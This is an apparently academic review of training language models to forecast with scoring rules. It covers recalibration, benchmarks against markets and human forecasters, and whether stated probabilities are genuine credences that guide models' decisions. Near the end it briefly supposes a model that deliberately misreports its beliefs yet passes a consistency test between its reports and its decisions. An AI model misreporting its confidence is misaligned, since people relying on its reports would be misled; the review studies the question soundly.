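| ALPHABET, one date per event | 47.2% | 0.668 | 53.2% | 0.540 |
| ALPHABET, several dates per event | 50.5% | 0.626 | 57.9% | 0.528 |
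| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 50.0% | 0.624 | 58.9% | 0.497 |

Training made a mid-sized model forecast nearly as well as a much stronger general model. Training on several forecast dates per event instead of one helped most when the outcome was far off. It improved the Brier score by 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead and by 0.017 for those made in the last three days. On Forecast-Dojo, though, training on one date per event did only slightly better than a guided research procedure that didn't change the model's parameters.

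The OpenForecaster method, which trains a model on preselected articles, made forecasts worse on Forecast-Dojo and better on FutureX. After training, the model used its tools 8.3 times per forecast, down from 12.4, so it based its forecasts on less evidence. Ye and colleagues think this is the likely reason for the method's small gains. Training a model only to forecast can evidently weaken the search that its forecasts depend on.

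To measure the two gaps separately, Ye and colleagues saved the articles that the untrained model and ALPHABET had found. They then asked four models to forecast from each set without any tools:

| Model that reads the articles | Untrained model's articles | ALPHABET's articles | No articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.623 | 0.612 | 0.725 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.649 | 0.638 | 0.763 |
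| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.801 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, trained as ALPHABET | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.765 |

All four readers forecast better with ALPHABET's articles, which lowered their Brier scores by 0.011 to 0.016, so the trained model had learned to find evidence that is useful to other readers as well as itself. Training improved the reading of evidence more. With the same articles, the trained model beat the untrained one by about 0.06. When each model read the articles it had found itself, the trained model's score was 0.074 lower, and about four-fifths of that difference came from better use of the evidence.

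The full agents differ by 0.105, which is more than 0.074. The untrained model scored 0.731 when it searched and forecast in one process, but 0.702 when it only had to read the articles it had found. Perhaps the untrained model handles a long series of searches badly, and training partly fixed that too.

### Would simple recalibration do as well?

Recalibrating a model's forecasts against past outcomes, without further training, takes almost no compute compared with reinforcement learning. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, concludes that both recalibrating forecasts and averaging several of them are worthwhile. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that combines news search, a supervisor that reconciles several forecasts, and statistical calibration. The system matched expert human forecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark that regularly adds new questions.

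A trained model should therefore compete against a recalibrated version of the untrained one. Suppose an untrained model states 0.8 for 50 events, of which 30 happen, and 0.4 for another 50, of which 10 happen. A trained model has better calibration and slightly better discrimination:

| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
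| Untrained, recalibrated | 0 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Trained | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Trained, recalibrated | 0 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

Training seems to improve the Brier score by 0.04, but recalibrating the original model without training it achieves the same improvement. When both models are recalibrated, the trained one scores 0.01 better, and only that gain requires training. For a fair comparison, both recalibrations should be fitted on the same past questions, with none from the test set.

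The main comparisons for these systems are between the trained model and the uncorrected untrained one, so they don't show how large this gain is. The evidence is mixed. In Turtel and colleagues' experiment with five scoring rules, more than half of the estimated improvement came from removing a general bias, which recalibration could also do. ALPHABET's results contain a similar component. Without any articles, the untrained model scored 0.801, worse than assigning equal probabilities to every option, and the trained one scored 0.765. Because the models had nothing to read, most of that difference probably comes from more cautious probabilities or better base rates, and correcting the untrained model's probabilities might have achieved much of it.

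Recalibration could not produce the other gains. ALPHABET named the right option in 50.5% of cases, compared with 41.6% for the untrained model, and scaling all of a model's probabilities up or down does not change which option it favours. Recalibration also cannot improve the search for articles. ALPHABET's lead over the untrained model was about 0.025 larger with articles than without them, which suggests that it gets more information from what it reads.

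Mantic's first model offers weaker evidence of the same kind. In the best combination of models that Mantic found, the trained model and Grok 4 contributed most, because the trained model's errors differed from those of the frontier models. But training may not have caused that difference, since GPT-OSS-120B, the model Mantic trained, might already have made different errors from the others.

### General models, market prices and human forecasters

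Scores from different papers are hard to compare because the questions, dates and tools differ, so it is safer to compare systems tested on the same questions. Xu and colleagues decline to rank systems across papers, citing an audit that found large gaps in what 12 benchmark papers disclosed.

Polymarket prices are still more accurate than language models' forecasts on the questions in Forecast-Dojo. Ye, Wang and colleagues tested 12 models, and the best had a Brier score of 0.546, against 0.498 for the market on the same dates. Research tools improved the forecasts of all 12. ALPHABET scored 0.626, well behind both the market and the best model, although the two papers may have handled unusable answers differently. Measured by the log score, ALPHABET typically gave the actual outcome about two-thirds of the probability that the market gave it, compared with about half for the untrained model.

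A market price already reflects the research of many people, some of whom use AI systems themselves, so a model can forecast well and still do worse than the price. *AIA Forecaster* did worse than the consensus on heavily traded markets, but combining its forecasts with the consensus gave better results than the consensus alone. The system must therefore have had some information, or some way of weighing it, that the consensus did not reflect.

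The best AI systems have quickly caught up with human forecasters. Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots trailed by 8.9 to 20 points per question in four seasons between mid-2024 and mid-2025, by 1.25 points in spring 2026, and by 0.26 that summer. The summer gap has a p-value of 0.935, which implies a standard error of about 3 points. The two teams may be equally good, but the data would also fit a real lead of 5 points for either side. Four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every bot on the individual leaderboard.

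Other comparisons have had similar results. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the forecasting company Preseen, reports that in July the Forecasting Research Institute found AI agents statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament, for the first time, and that other AI systems came second and fifth. *Tetlock Among the Machines* compares such tournament results to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head tests.

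Trading profits are weaker evidence, because people whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about their results. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a founder who claimed his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, another prediction market.

Little of this success is known to come from training with scoring rules. Alexander explains that an "AI superforecaster" is usually a general frontier model inside a program that guides it through a long research process, and the Hindustan Times article describes the tournament bots the same way. Forecasting training may still have contributed, because Mantic, one of the two systems that beat every human in the Metaculus Cup, had already trained its own forecasting model, and the companies behind the frontier models may have used forecasting questions in training without saying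 so. But on present evidence, general ability and good research took AI systems to the level of human experts, and training with a scoring rule has mainly let smaller or cheaper models approach that level.

### Small and correlated test sets

Most of these tests are small. OpenForecaster was tested on its 302 questions and only 86 from FutureX. At an accuracy of around 50%, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points with 302 questions and 11 with 86. Chandak and colleagues started with 1,000 test questions but discarded most of them because another model could not answer them with a search tool, the event had happened earlier than the article suggested, or the question failed a manual check. Careful checks against leakage therefore make the results noisier by shrinking the test set.

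Questions also share outcomes. Forecast-Dojo has 797 test forecasts but only 230 events, and a surprise in one event spoils all the forecasts about it. If errors about the same event have a correlation of r, and each event has m forecasts, then n forecasts carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. With about 3.5 forecasts per event and a correlation of 0.5, the 797 forecasts are worth about 357. With perfect correlation, they are worth 230. Ye and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole events when they calculate uncertainty. Their 95% range for ALPHABET's Brier score is 0.574 to 0.677, and for the untrained model it is 0.685 to 0.777.

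Resampling events does not account for causes that several events share. A single ceasefire could settle ten questions about oil prices, shipping and elections. All of Forecast-Dojo's test events fall within three months, and FutureWorld's daily comparison used one set of 500 questions with outcomes due almost at once. A model that happened to expect the right trend would look skilled on many questions. Only tests in several separate periods can show whether the skill lasts.

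### Consistency checks

For questions that resolve years from now, researchers can check whether a model's forecasts are consistent with each other. The chance that a law passes by 2027 cannot exceed the chance that it passes by 2028, and the chances that an event happens and that it doesn't must add up to 1. Chandak and colleagues used checks developed by Paleka and others to test OpenForecaster on questions that run up to 2028, without giving it any news. After training, its results improved by 44% on arbitrage-based measures and by 19% on statistical measures of inconsistency.

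Arbitrage is a guaranteed profit from inconsistent prices. If a model gives a party a 60% chance of winning and a 60% chance of losing, and $1 bets are priced at those probabilities, a trader can sell a bet on each outcome for 60 cents. The trader collects $1.20, pays out $1 whichever outcome occurs, and keeps 20 cents.

The training reward scores each forecast separately, so it doesn't penalize such contradictions directly, but it still discourages them. The two 60% forecasts have Brier losses of 0.16 and 0.36, or 0.52 in total, whichever way the election goes. Two 50% forecasts would have a lower total loss of 0.50, also regardless of the result. Better scores therefore tend to bring greater consistency, and according to Chandak and colleagues, Paleka and others found that the two are strongly correlated across forecasters.

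A consistent model can still be inaccurate. One that states 50% for every event and for its opposite passes the second check without knowing anything about the events. The checks matter most for forecasts that can never be compared with an outcome. To demonstrate its second model, Mantic made 100,000 forecasts of the revenue and earnings of large American companies in 50 scenarios, each once as if the scenario happens and once as if it does not. Only one forecast in each pair can be compared with a real outcome. For the other, a developer can at least check that the company's expected revenue, with no assumption about the scenario, lies between the two forecasts.

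## What would make a stated probability a credence?

A model's rain forecasts can be useful even if the model believes nothing about the weather. Belief matters when people also rely on the model for other tasks, such as packing a suitcase or scheduling a roof repair. We can expect the model to take the chance of rain into account in those tasks only if a forecast of "0.7" expresses a degree of belief.

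Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, distinguish eliciting useful probabilities from a model from measuring its credences. A developer who wants to flag doubtful claims needs only useful probabilities, but researchers who want a model to be honest about its confidence also need it to have credences. Keeling and Street conclude that researchers usually mean it literally when they say a model has some level of confidence, and that it is plausible but unproven that language models have credences. They add that the usual methods of measuring credences might fail even if models have them.

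### What a credence has to do

One tradition ties credence to action. In 1926 Frank Ramsey described the strength of a belief as, roughly, how far a person is willing to act on it. Bruno de Finetti measured it with bets. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if it rains. If a person is equally willing to buy or sell the ticket for 70 cents, her credence in rain is 0.7. Leonard Savage started from preferences among acts whose outcomes depend on facts such as whether it rains. He proved that a person whose preferences satisfy certain axioms chooses as if she were maximising expected utility with one particular set of credences.

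The umbrella decision works the same way, because a resident with threshold t should carry an umbrella when her credence in rain is above t. If she carries it when t is 0.6 but not when t is 0.8, she acts as if her credence is between 0.6 and 0.8.

Choices are an imperfect guide to credences, though. They also depend on what a person wants, so the textbook chapter *Probabilism* introduces the betting account by assuming that people care only about money. *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference* (Rabinowicz and Eriksson 2014) points out that offering a bet can change the credence it was meant to reveal. If a stranger offers generous odds on a dry day, for example, you may suspect that he has reason to expect rain. Other philosophers imagine a monk who has no preferences but still thinks rain is likely.

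Behaviourists treat a credence as a summary of choices, while mentalists treat it as a real mental state that combines with desires to cause choices. Keeling and Street think that researchers who attribute confidence to language models have the mentalist view in mind, because those researchers hope to learn something about how the model works.

Credences should also be consistent with one another. According to probabilism, rational credences obey the axioms of probability, so a person with a credence of 0.7 in rain should have a credence of 0.3 in no rain. The philosopher James Joyce (1998) defended this view by arguing from accuracy rather than betting losses.

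The Brier score gives the argument a simple geometry. Suppose a person's credences in rain and no rain are 0.8 and 0.4, which we can draw as the point (0.8, 0.4). The truth is (1, 0) if it rains and (0, 1) if it doesn't, and the Brier score, summed over both claims, is the squared distance from the person's point to the truth. Credences that sum to 1 lie on the straight line between (1, 0) and (0, 1). Moving from (0.8, 0.4) to the nearest point on that line, (0.7, 0.3), lowers the score from 0.20 to 0.18 if it rains and from 1.00 to 0.98 if it doesn't. For every point off the line, some point on it is more accurate whether or not it rains. As *Accuracy and the credence-belief connection* explains, the argument assumes that accuracy is the only fundamental source of a credence's epistemic value.

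Credences should be coherent, but coherence is a poor test of whether something has credences. People have credences even though theirs are never perfectly coherent, and a printed card reading "rain 70%, no rain 30%" is coherent without having any. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, contrast a person with contradictory beliefs, who is irrational, with a toaster, to which standards of rationality don't apply.

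A rational person's credences also change with the evidence. In the rainy town, for example, a low barometer reading should raise someone's credence in rain from 0.7 to 0.9. Hofweber and colleagues doubt that this requirement applies to present language models. They tie evidence to perception and to learning from other people, and they note that fine-tuning changes a model from outside, without the model responding to reasons. Their view seems too strict for forecasting agents. ALPHABET forecasts better when it can read news articles, and reading the news is a way of learning from other people.

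Some philosophers look for a representation inside the model. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, recommend this because it is unclear that language models have preferences and because they act almost entirely through text. They propose four conditions that an internal state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- It is accurate on subjects where we would expect the model to know the truth.
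- It is coherent, including when someone rewords a claim or combines it with others.
- It works in the same way across subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- The model uses it as one would use a belief when it produces its output.

They illustrate the last condition with a model that has to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple on a rainy day. If researchers altered the state that represents "umbrellas keep people dry" so that it registered as false, the model might choose the newspaper instead of the umbrella. That switch would be evidence that the model had been using the state as a belief.

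Interpretationists hold that a system has whatever beliefs best make sense of its behaviour as a whole, so they don't require any particular kind of inner state.

Now suppose a model writes calibrated and informative numbers, but nothing else it does depends on the probabilities it states. The accounts give different verdicts on it:

| What a credence requires | Verdict on this model |
|---|---|
| Choices that fit the probability | Fails, except in the narrow sense that writing a number is a choice |
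| Coherence | May pass, but so does a printed card |
| Response to evidence | Passes as far as its reports are concerned |
| An internal representation that the model uses as a belief | Fails, because only the reports depend on it |
| The best interpretation of its behaviour | Unclear, because its reports suggest a credence and its other conduct does not |

### Saying "yes" every time and stating 0.7

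A model also has an answer probability, and Hofweber and colleagues define credence in terms of that. They ask the model "Is it the case that p?", add up the probabilities of every way of assenting and of every way of dissenting, and set

credence = assent / (assent + dissent).

If a model gives 0.90 to "yes", 0.05 to "sure", 0.04 to "no" and 0.01 to a refusal, its credence is 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96.

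Keeling and Street reject a formula of this kind because it ignores replies such as "probably" and "unsure", which also express an attitude, and because rewording the question can change the result. Hofweber and colleagues deliberately leave out expressions of certainty and doubt so that they can ask whether "I am certain" matches the model's credence. They couldn't do so if the phrase were part of the measurement.

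Reinforcement learning causes a more serious problem for this definition. Under the combined reward of Damani and colleagues, the ideal policy when the chance of rain is 70% is to answer "yes" every time and state 0.7. The same training would also move the probability of answering "yes" to 1 when the chance of rain is 51%, so that probability doesn't measure how strongly the model believes it will rain. Similarly, a person who answers "yes" in a quiz whenever she is more than half sure isn't necessarily certain. Yet the formula counts the model as certain of rain and treats its stated 0.7 as a misreport. The formula suits base models and typed decision models better, because their training scores the answer probability itself. In a model trained with the combined reward, the stated number is the better candidate for a credence.

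Keeling and Street also object to treating a stated number as the model's credence. A model samples its words at random, so it might have given a different number, and the one it gave may not match its credence. Training with a scoring rule weakens this objection, since a well-trained model writes nearly the same number each time. But a steady number might still not express a belief, so it matters how training produces it.

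### Eliciting a credence and training a report

Economists use scoring rules to find out what people already believe. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a scheme in which a person who states probability x for an event receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the event happens and 1 − x² dollars if it does not. This is the Brier reward plus one dollar, so she maximises her expected earnings by stating her credence.

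This expectation is based on her own probabilities. Suppose her credence in rain is 0.7 but it rains on only half of such days. She would earn 75 cents on average by stating 0.5 and 71 cents by stating 0.7, but she doesn't know this, so her report reveals her credence even though it is wrong. This works only if she has a credence, wants the money, and chooses the report that she expects to earn the most.

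Herrmann and Levinstein point out that such payments are of no use with a language model, which can't receive money and may not care about it. Training with a scoring rule doesn't depend on a payment that the model wants. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters after each scored report, and the model need not know the rule or want a high score. If b is a person's credence, f is how often the event happens on questions that the model treats alike, and q is the stated probability, the two calculations are

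elicitation: expected loss = b(1 − b) + (q − b)²
training: average loss = f(1 − f) + (q − f)².

The algebra is the same, but b is the forecaster's belief and f is a frequency in the training data. In elicitation, the forecaster uses b to work out her expected score for each report and chooses the best one. In training, the score is averaged over actual outcomes, and the algorithm moves the model's reports towards f. We can therefore explain why training produces calibrated reports by pointing out that the scoring rule is proper, without assuming that the model believes anything.

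Even a very simple device can do this. It has one dial for low-pressure mornings and one for high-pressure mornings, both starting at 0.5. Each evening, its owner moves the dial for that morning's pressure a tenth of the way towards 1 if it rained, or towards 0 if it didn't. Each adjustment is a gradient step on the Brier loss. After a few months, the dials hover around 0.9 and 0.5 respectively. The device then forecasts almost as well as the calibrated forecaster with a barometer, but hardly anyone would say that it has a degree of belief about rain.

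Elicitation and training differ most clearly when a credence is wrong. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.9 in events that happen 70% of the time, and its reports start at 0.9. Successful elicitation would leave the reports at 0.9, but training moves them to 0.7. The model's credence may have moved too, or it may still be 0.9 and the model has learned to subtract 0.2 before it writes. The reward is the same in both cases, and would be the same if the model had no credence at all.

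Training might still produce a model that has credences and wants a high score. The elicitation account would apply to that model too, and it would state its credences honestly as long as it couldn't influence the outcomes. But calibrated reports alone don't show that training has produced such a model.

### The argument that training produces only a reporting behaviour

These points support a sceptical argument with three premises:

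1. A source can give calibrated and informative numbers without having a credence about the event.
2. The reward depends only on the stated number and the outcome, so it is the same for every internal process that writes the same numbers.
3. A result that we would expect equally with or without a credence is no evidence of a credence.

If all three are true, a model's success in this training does not show that it has credences.

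Something without beliefs can easily be well calibrated. In a town where it rains on 70% of days, a permanent sign that reads "70% chance of rain" is as well calibrated as a forecaster who always states the base rate, and it is equally uninformative about which days will be wet.

A correction table is a closer match for a good forecaster. Suppose a clerk receives the numbers of the forecaster who uses the barometer but exaggerates, and uses a table to change every 99% to 90% and every 85% to 50%. The clerk doesn't know that the numbers are about rain, and he has no opinion about the weather. His forecasts are still as good as those of the calibrated forecaster with a barometer, because the other forecaster's beliefs provide all the information and the table corrects the exaggeration.

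The probabilities from the separate classifier that Damani and colleagues trained were likewise not credences of the model whose answers it judged. Stephanie Lin and colleagues, cited by Keeling and Street, remark that a model could also be calibrated simply by imitating a calibrated person.

Training can alter any parameter that influenced the response, not just the part of the model that writes the number. In the method of Turtel and colleagues, it reinforces the reasoning along with the forecast. A new way of weighing evidence could therefore spread to everything else the model does. The premise about the reward means only that the reward can't favour a model with this wider understanding over one that writes the same numbers without it.

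The conclusion is only that success doesn't prove the model has a credence, not that the model lacks one. Herrmann and Levinstein criticise a similar inference, that language models can't have beliefs because their training only rewards them for predicting text. A system may track the truth as a means to some other goal. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet they form many true beliefs.

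### Informative forecasts on new questions

A defender of credences can reply that the sign and the clerk are unfair comparisons. The sign displays the same thing every day, and the clerk repeats another person's judgement. A trained model gives higher probabilities to events that are more likely, even on questions it has never seen. Something inside the model must therefore vary with the event's likelihood before the number appears.

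The number a model writes depends only on its internal state and random sampling, so the state must carry at least as much information about the outcome as the number does. But a state can carry information without being a belief. Hofweber and colleagues note that tracks in the snow carry information about which animals have passed, although the snow knows nothing about them. Keeling and Street add that even a state that reliably differs between true and false claims need not be like a belief. It could be something like a desire, if the model's desires happened to correlate with the truth.

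The internal estimate can also be very crude. Suppose the answer is "yes" for 10% of questions that ask whether something will change by a deadline, and for 80% of questions that ask whether something will continue. A model that recognises only these two kinds of question, and states 0.1 for the first and 0.8 for the second, is calibrated on new questions. With equal numbers of each kind, its AUROC is 0.85, higher than that of any model in Turtel and colleagues' comparison of scoring rules. It could achieve this without representing anything about tariffs or elections. One might still call its numbers credences based on very little evidence, since a person who knew only the wording of each question should give the same ones. But a model can make informative forecasts on new questions without understanding much about the events.

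Sensitivity to particular evidence is harder to explain this way. The trained ALPHABET model forecast much better with articles than without them, so its forecasts depended on the articles' content, as credences should depend on evidence. But the untrained model also improved when it had articles, so this result is weaker support for the idea that training creates credences. Discrimination also rose only slightly in Turtel and colleagues' experiment. Much of the useful information seems to have been in the models already. If that information amounted to a credence, training may mainly have taught the models to report it.

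Keeling and Street consider a more general argument of this kind, an inference to the best explanation. If a model can find its way around a simulated room from text descriptions, the best explanation might be that it has degrees of belief about the room. They reply that statistical patterns in language might explain the same ability, so the argument needs further evidence. The same is true of an argument from good forecast scores alone, since they give a credence only one ability to explain. A credence becomes the better explanation when one estimate accounts for several abilities, such as stating a probability, deciding whether to take an umbrella and answering a reworded question.

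### People also learn calibration from feedback

Human forecasters improve by comparing their forecasts with what happened, and nobody concludes from this that they no longer have beliefs. Feedback alone therefore doesn't seem to be a reason to deny that a model's stated probabilities are credences.

A probability that a model has been trained to report can still express a credence, because where a skill comes from doesn't settle whether a belief lies behind it. But a better score after training doesn't show that the report expresses one. The same doubt arises about people. A forecaster who finds that it rains less often than she predicted could become less sure of rain, or she could stay just as sure and write lower numbers because they score better. Her improved score wouldn't show which had happened.

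When a person says it will probably rain, we can look for other evidence that she believes it, such as whether she cancels her picnic and whether a dry day surprises her. We also know that she had beliefs about the weather before anyone scored her. Keeling and Street argue that a model's remarks about its own confidence are weaker evidence, because training on human text teaches a model to talk like a person who has beliefs, whether or not it has any. Scoring-rule training adds another reason for caution, since a model may write "I am 70% sure" because that number earned a high reward.

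But that reward also removes part of the worry about imitation. People's habits of speech can no longer fully explain the number, because training tied it to outcomes. "I am 70% sure" has become reliable evidence about the event, even if it is still doubtful whether it tells us anything about the model's state of mind.

### Training for truth

Hofweber and colleagues reply by appealing to a state's purpose. A false belief is defective just because it is false, but imagining that one is the head chef of a French restaurant is not defective when one isn't. They argue that a pretrained model's internal states exist to predict text, so a false one is not defective if it helps with that task. Fine-tuning that rewards truthful answers can give these states a new purpose, which can turn them into beliefs if they already represent the world.

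If purpose comes from what training selects, the states behind forecasts trained with a scoring rule have accuracy as part of their purpose. These forecasts seem a particularly good case because their reward depends on what happens, such as who wins an election, and not on a rater's opinion. Hofweber and colleagues admit that human feedback rewards what people think is true. The Brier reward is also the measure of accuracy they use to explain why credences should be coherent.

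There are two difficulties. First, if the grader is flawed, training rewards agreement with the grader, including its mistakes. Second, a purpose tied to truth isn't enough for belief. A thermometer that reads five degrees too high is defective because its reading is false, but it has no beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues avoid this objection by assuming that the model's states already represent the world, which is much of what a sceptic doubts.

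Herrmann and Levinstein would also question the contrast with pretraining. In their view, a model trained only to predict text might represent the truth because that helps it predict. The important question is whether the model has and uses such a representation, and we can't answer it from the training goal alone, old or new.

### Whether a useful pattern is enough

On an interpretationist view, having a credence consists in showing a certain pattern of reports and conduct, so the whole argument may seem to rest on the mistake of looking for a credence behind that pattern. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that every viable interpretationist theory implies that language agents (systems built around a language model that act as well as write) have beliefs and desires. It reaches the same conclusion about theories that identify beliefs with certain dispositions to behave.

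A familiar worry is that interpretationist theories attribute beliefs too readily. *AI Wellbeing* acknowledges that some pure versions might attribute beliefs and desires even to thermometers, and that such cases could motivate adding requirements. The device with two dials raises the same worry, since we can predict its output perfectly well by assuming "it thinks rain is likely today". An interpretationist could accept that the device has a belief in some minimal sense, but then a calibrated model would have a credence only in a sense that also applies to the device.

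A system with beliefs might still represent claims only as true or false, and Keeling and Street stress that a credence also needs a degree. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, however, warns against assuming that ungraded belief exists, since we may just be applying an ungraded word, "belief", to states that come in degrees.

Under interpretationism, whether a stated number is a credence depends on everything the system does, not only on its reports. If a model states a 70% chance of rain but consistently plans as though rain were very unlikely, the best interpretation may be that its credence in rain is low and its reports are misleading, or that it has no stable credence about rain.

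Reports alone also fit more than one combination of belief and desire. Suppose a model states a 0.79 probability of rain. It might have a credence of 0.79 and aim only for the best Brier score. Or it might have a credence of 0.9 and aim for a good Brier score, but also prefer to state moderate numbers. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* added a bonus to its reward for stating probabilities near 0.5, and a model that valued this bonus would have such a preference. An interpreter who sees only forecasts can't distinguish the two cases, but a decision could. Suppose the model must decide for a resident who is better off taking an umbrella only if the probability of rain is above 0.85. If it aims to minimise her expected loss, it should leave the umbrella at home if its credence is 0.79 and take it if its credence is 0.9.

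## Do trained reports draw on a state that also guides what the model does?

A trained model's stated probability might express a credence, a state that also guides its decisions, or it might come from a separate reporting skill. The two possibilities predict different results in five kinds of test:

| Test | If the number expresses a credence | If it comes from a separate reporting skill |
|---|---|---|
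| Conduct | The model bets, abstains and searches as the number implies | Its decisions need not fit the number |
| Internal source | A signal that precedes the number predicts both the number and the decisions | A signal may predict the number but not the decisions |
| Intervention | Changing the signal changes the number and the decisions together | Changing the signal changes only the number |
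| Updating | New evidence moves the number and the decisions by suitable amounts | New evidence may move the number correctly and leave the decisions alone |
| Reasoning | Changing a reason that the model relied on changes both | The number changes alone, or not at all |

Most of the evidence comes from models that had ordinary post-training and were not trained with a scoring rule. It is relevant to whether language models can have a state that guides what they do, but leaves open whether training with a scoring rule creates such a state or connects it to the probabilities they report.

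### Acting on a stated probability

Suppose a model states a 60% chance of rain, then refuses a bet that wins $2 if it rains and loses $1 if it does not. At 60%, the bet gains 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = $0.80 on average, and it breaks even at a chance of one third. The model seems to act as if rain were much less likely than it stated, but it might have a credence of 0.6 and dislike betting. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) points out that the same choice can fit different beliefs if the preferences differ too.

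A researcher can help separate these explanations by also offering the model the other side of the bet, where it wins $1 if the day stays dry and loses $2 if it rains. This bet is good only if the chance of rain is below one third. A model that accepts it contradicts its own report, while a model that refuses both bets probably avoids bets in general. The researcher could also pose the same problem without a bet, by asking the model to decide whether to pack an umbrella for somebody who wants one whenever the chance of rain is above one third.

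In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) ran this test systematically on nine models with ordinary post-training. The models judged whether patients had kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was the werewolf, and which way the results of social science experiments would go. For each of 500 cases per topic, Smolin and Wilder collected three probability judgements and 13 decisions, all from separate prompts. Many of the decisions were equivalent. For example, in one prompt the model had to act if the probability was above one third, in another a missed case was twice as bad as a false alarm, and in another the model could take the 2-to-1 bet.

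They then looked for a single number z per case, between 0 and 1, that could explain all 16 outputs. Their formula for a decision is

log-odds of acting = a + b · log-odds of z,

where b is positive, so a higher z always makes the action more likely. The values of a and b can differ between prompts. The model acts half the time when the log-odds of z equal −a/b, which gives its real threshold for that prompt. If it follows instructions perfectly, this threshold is one third in all three versions.

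For the most capable models, a z inferred from the probability judgements alone predicted the decisions well, and a z inferred from the decisions predicted the judgements. The concordance, a measure like AUROC that also works for graded outputs, was between 0.8 and 0.95. For the best models, the one stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other outputs combined. The best models also acted at thresholds close to the instructed ones. When the prompt described the action as a bet, weaker models often needed a higher z before they would act. A weak model that states 60% and refuses a good bet may therefore still have an orderly degree of belief, but need a higher one before it bets.

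Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, looked for information that affects a model's decisions but is missing from its reports. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, and 30 of them have it. In separate conversations, the model diagnoses 20 of these patients as ill and the other 80 as healthy. The disease is present in 12 of the 20 (60%) and 18 of the 80 (22.5%). The reports are perfectly calibrated, but the diagnoses draw on information that the reports leave out.

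They found such a gap in all 16 combinations of four diagnostic tasks and four model settings: GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, GPT-5 with high reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The gap was usually small for the stronger models. Using the model's decision along with its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by an average of 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 15% for Llama. Recalibrating the reports did not close the gap. In the example it could not, because changing every 30% to another number still gives all 100 patients the same probability.

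Random variation in the reports can produce the same result. If a model's estimate for a patient is 0.5 but it happens to write 0.3, its diagnosis in another conversation may still reflect the 0.5. The diagnosis then adds information beyond the report, even though both come from one estimate. Passing the test also proves little, as Yamin and colleagues stress, because a model that deliberately misreports its beliefs could pass.

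Scoring-rule training should narrow this gap. In the example, stating 0.6 and 0.225 for the two groups would lower the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.19, so training rewards the model for including the missing information in its report. But the reward does nothing to make the model's decisions follow the report.

### Knowing when not to answer

Researchers have studied abstaining more than any other decision. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models with ordinary post-training 1,000 multiple-choice questions about obscure facts. The models first answered every question and rated their confidence in a separate prompt. Then they saw the questions again with an option to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of them, mostly those where its answer probability had been low. Stated confidence predicted abstention in all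 four models, even after controlling for answer probability and question difficulty.

The models were much worse at adjusting their threshold. When the prompt told GPT-4o to abstain below about 46% confidence, it abstained about half the time on questions where its calibrated answer probability was 80%, though by its own confidence it should have answered. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found the opposite error, answering too often, on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. As the penalty for a wrong answer rose from 0 to 100, models kept answering about as often. If a right answer earns one point and abstaining earns nothing, a penalty of 100 makes answering worthwhile only above 99% confidence. Abstaining according to the models' own stated confidence would have avoided large losses.

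These results are compatible, because a model can abstain more often when it is less confident and still fail to move its threshold when the stakes change. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work that found a similar tendency in other decisions, where models reverted to their own preferences instead of adopting those the user specified. So a model that doesn't respond to a penalty may still have a credence, but no preference for scoring more points.

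The same paper cites a 2025 study by Arka Pal and colleagues, who found that well-calibrated reports do not necessarily lead to consistent actions. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) cites cases where models' stated confidence contradicted how they bet in prediction markets, used tools and responded to users who challenged an answer. In its own experiments, models played a chess-like game with hidden information. The confidence they stated about isolated positions overstated their performance in real games by 28 points for one side and 41 for the other. The confidence a model states outside a task may therefore be a poor guide to the estimate that guides its actions during the task.

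In ordinary models, stated confidence may be tied more closely to what the model does than to whether it is right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that confidence predicts whether a model later stands by its answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues likewise found that stated confidence was worse than answer probability at separating right answers from wrong ones, yet helped to predict abstention. Scoring-rule training moves stated confidence towards the truth but does not score the decision to stand by an answer, so it could weaken the existing link between confidence and behaviour.

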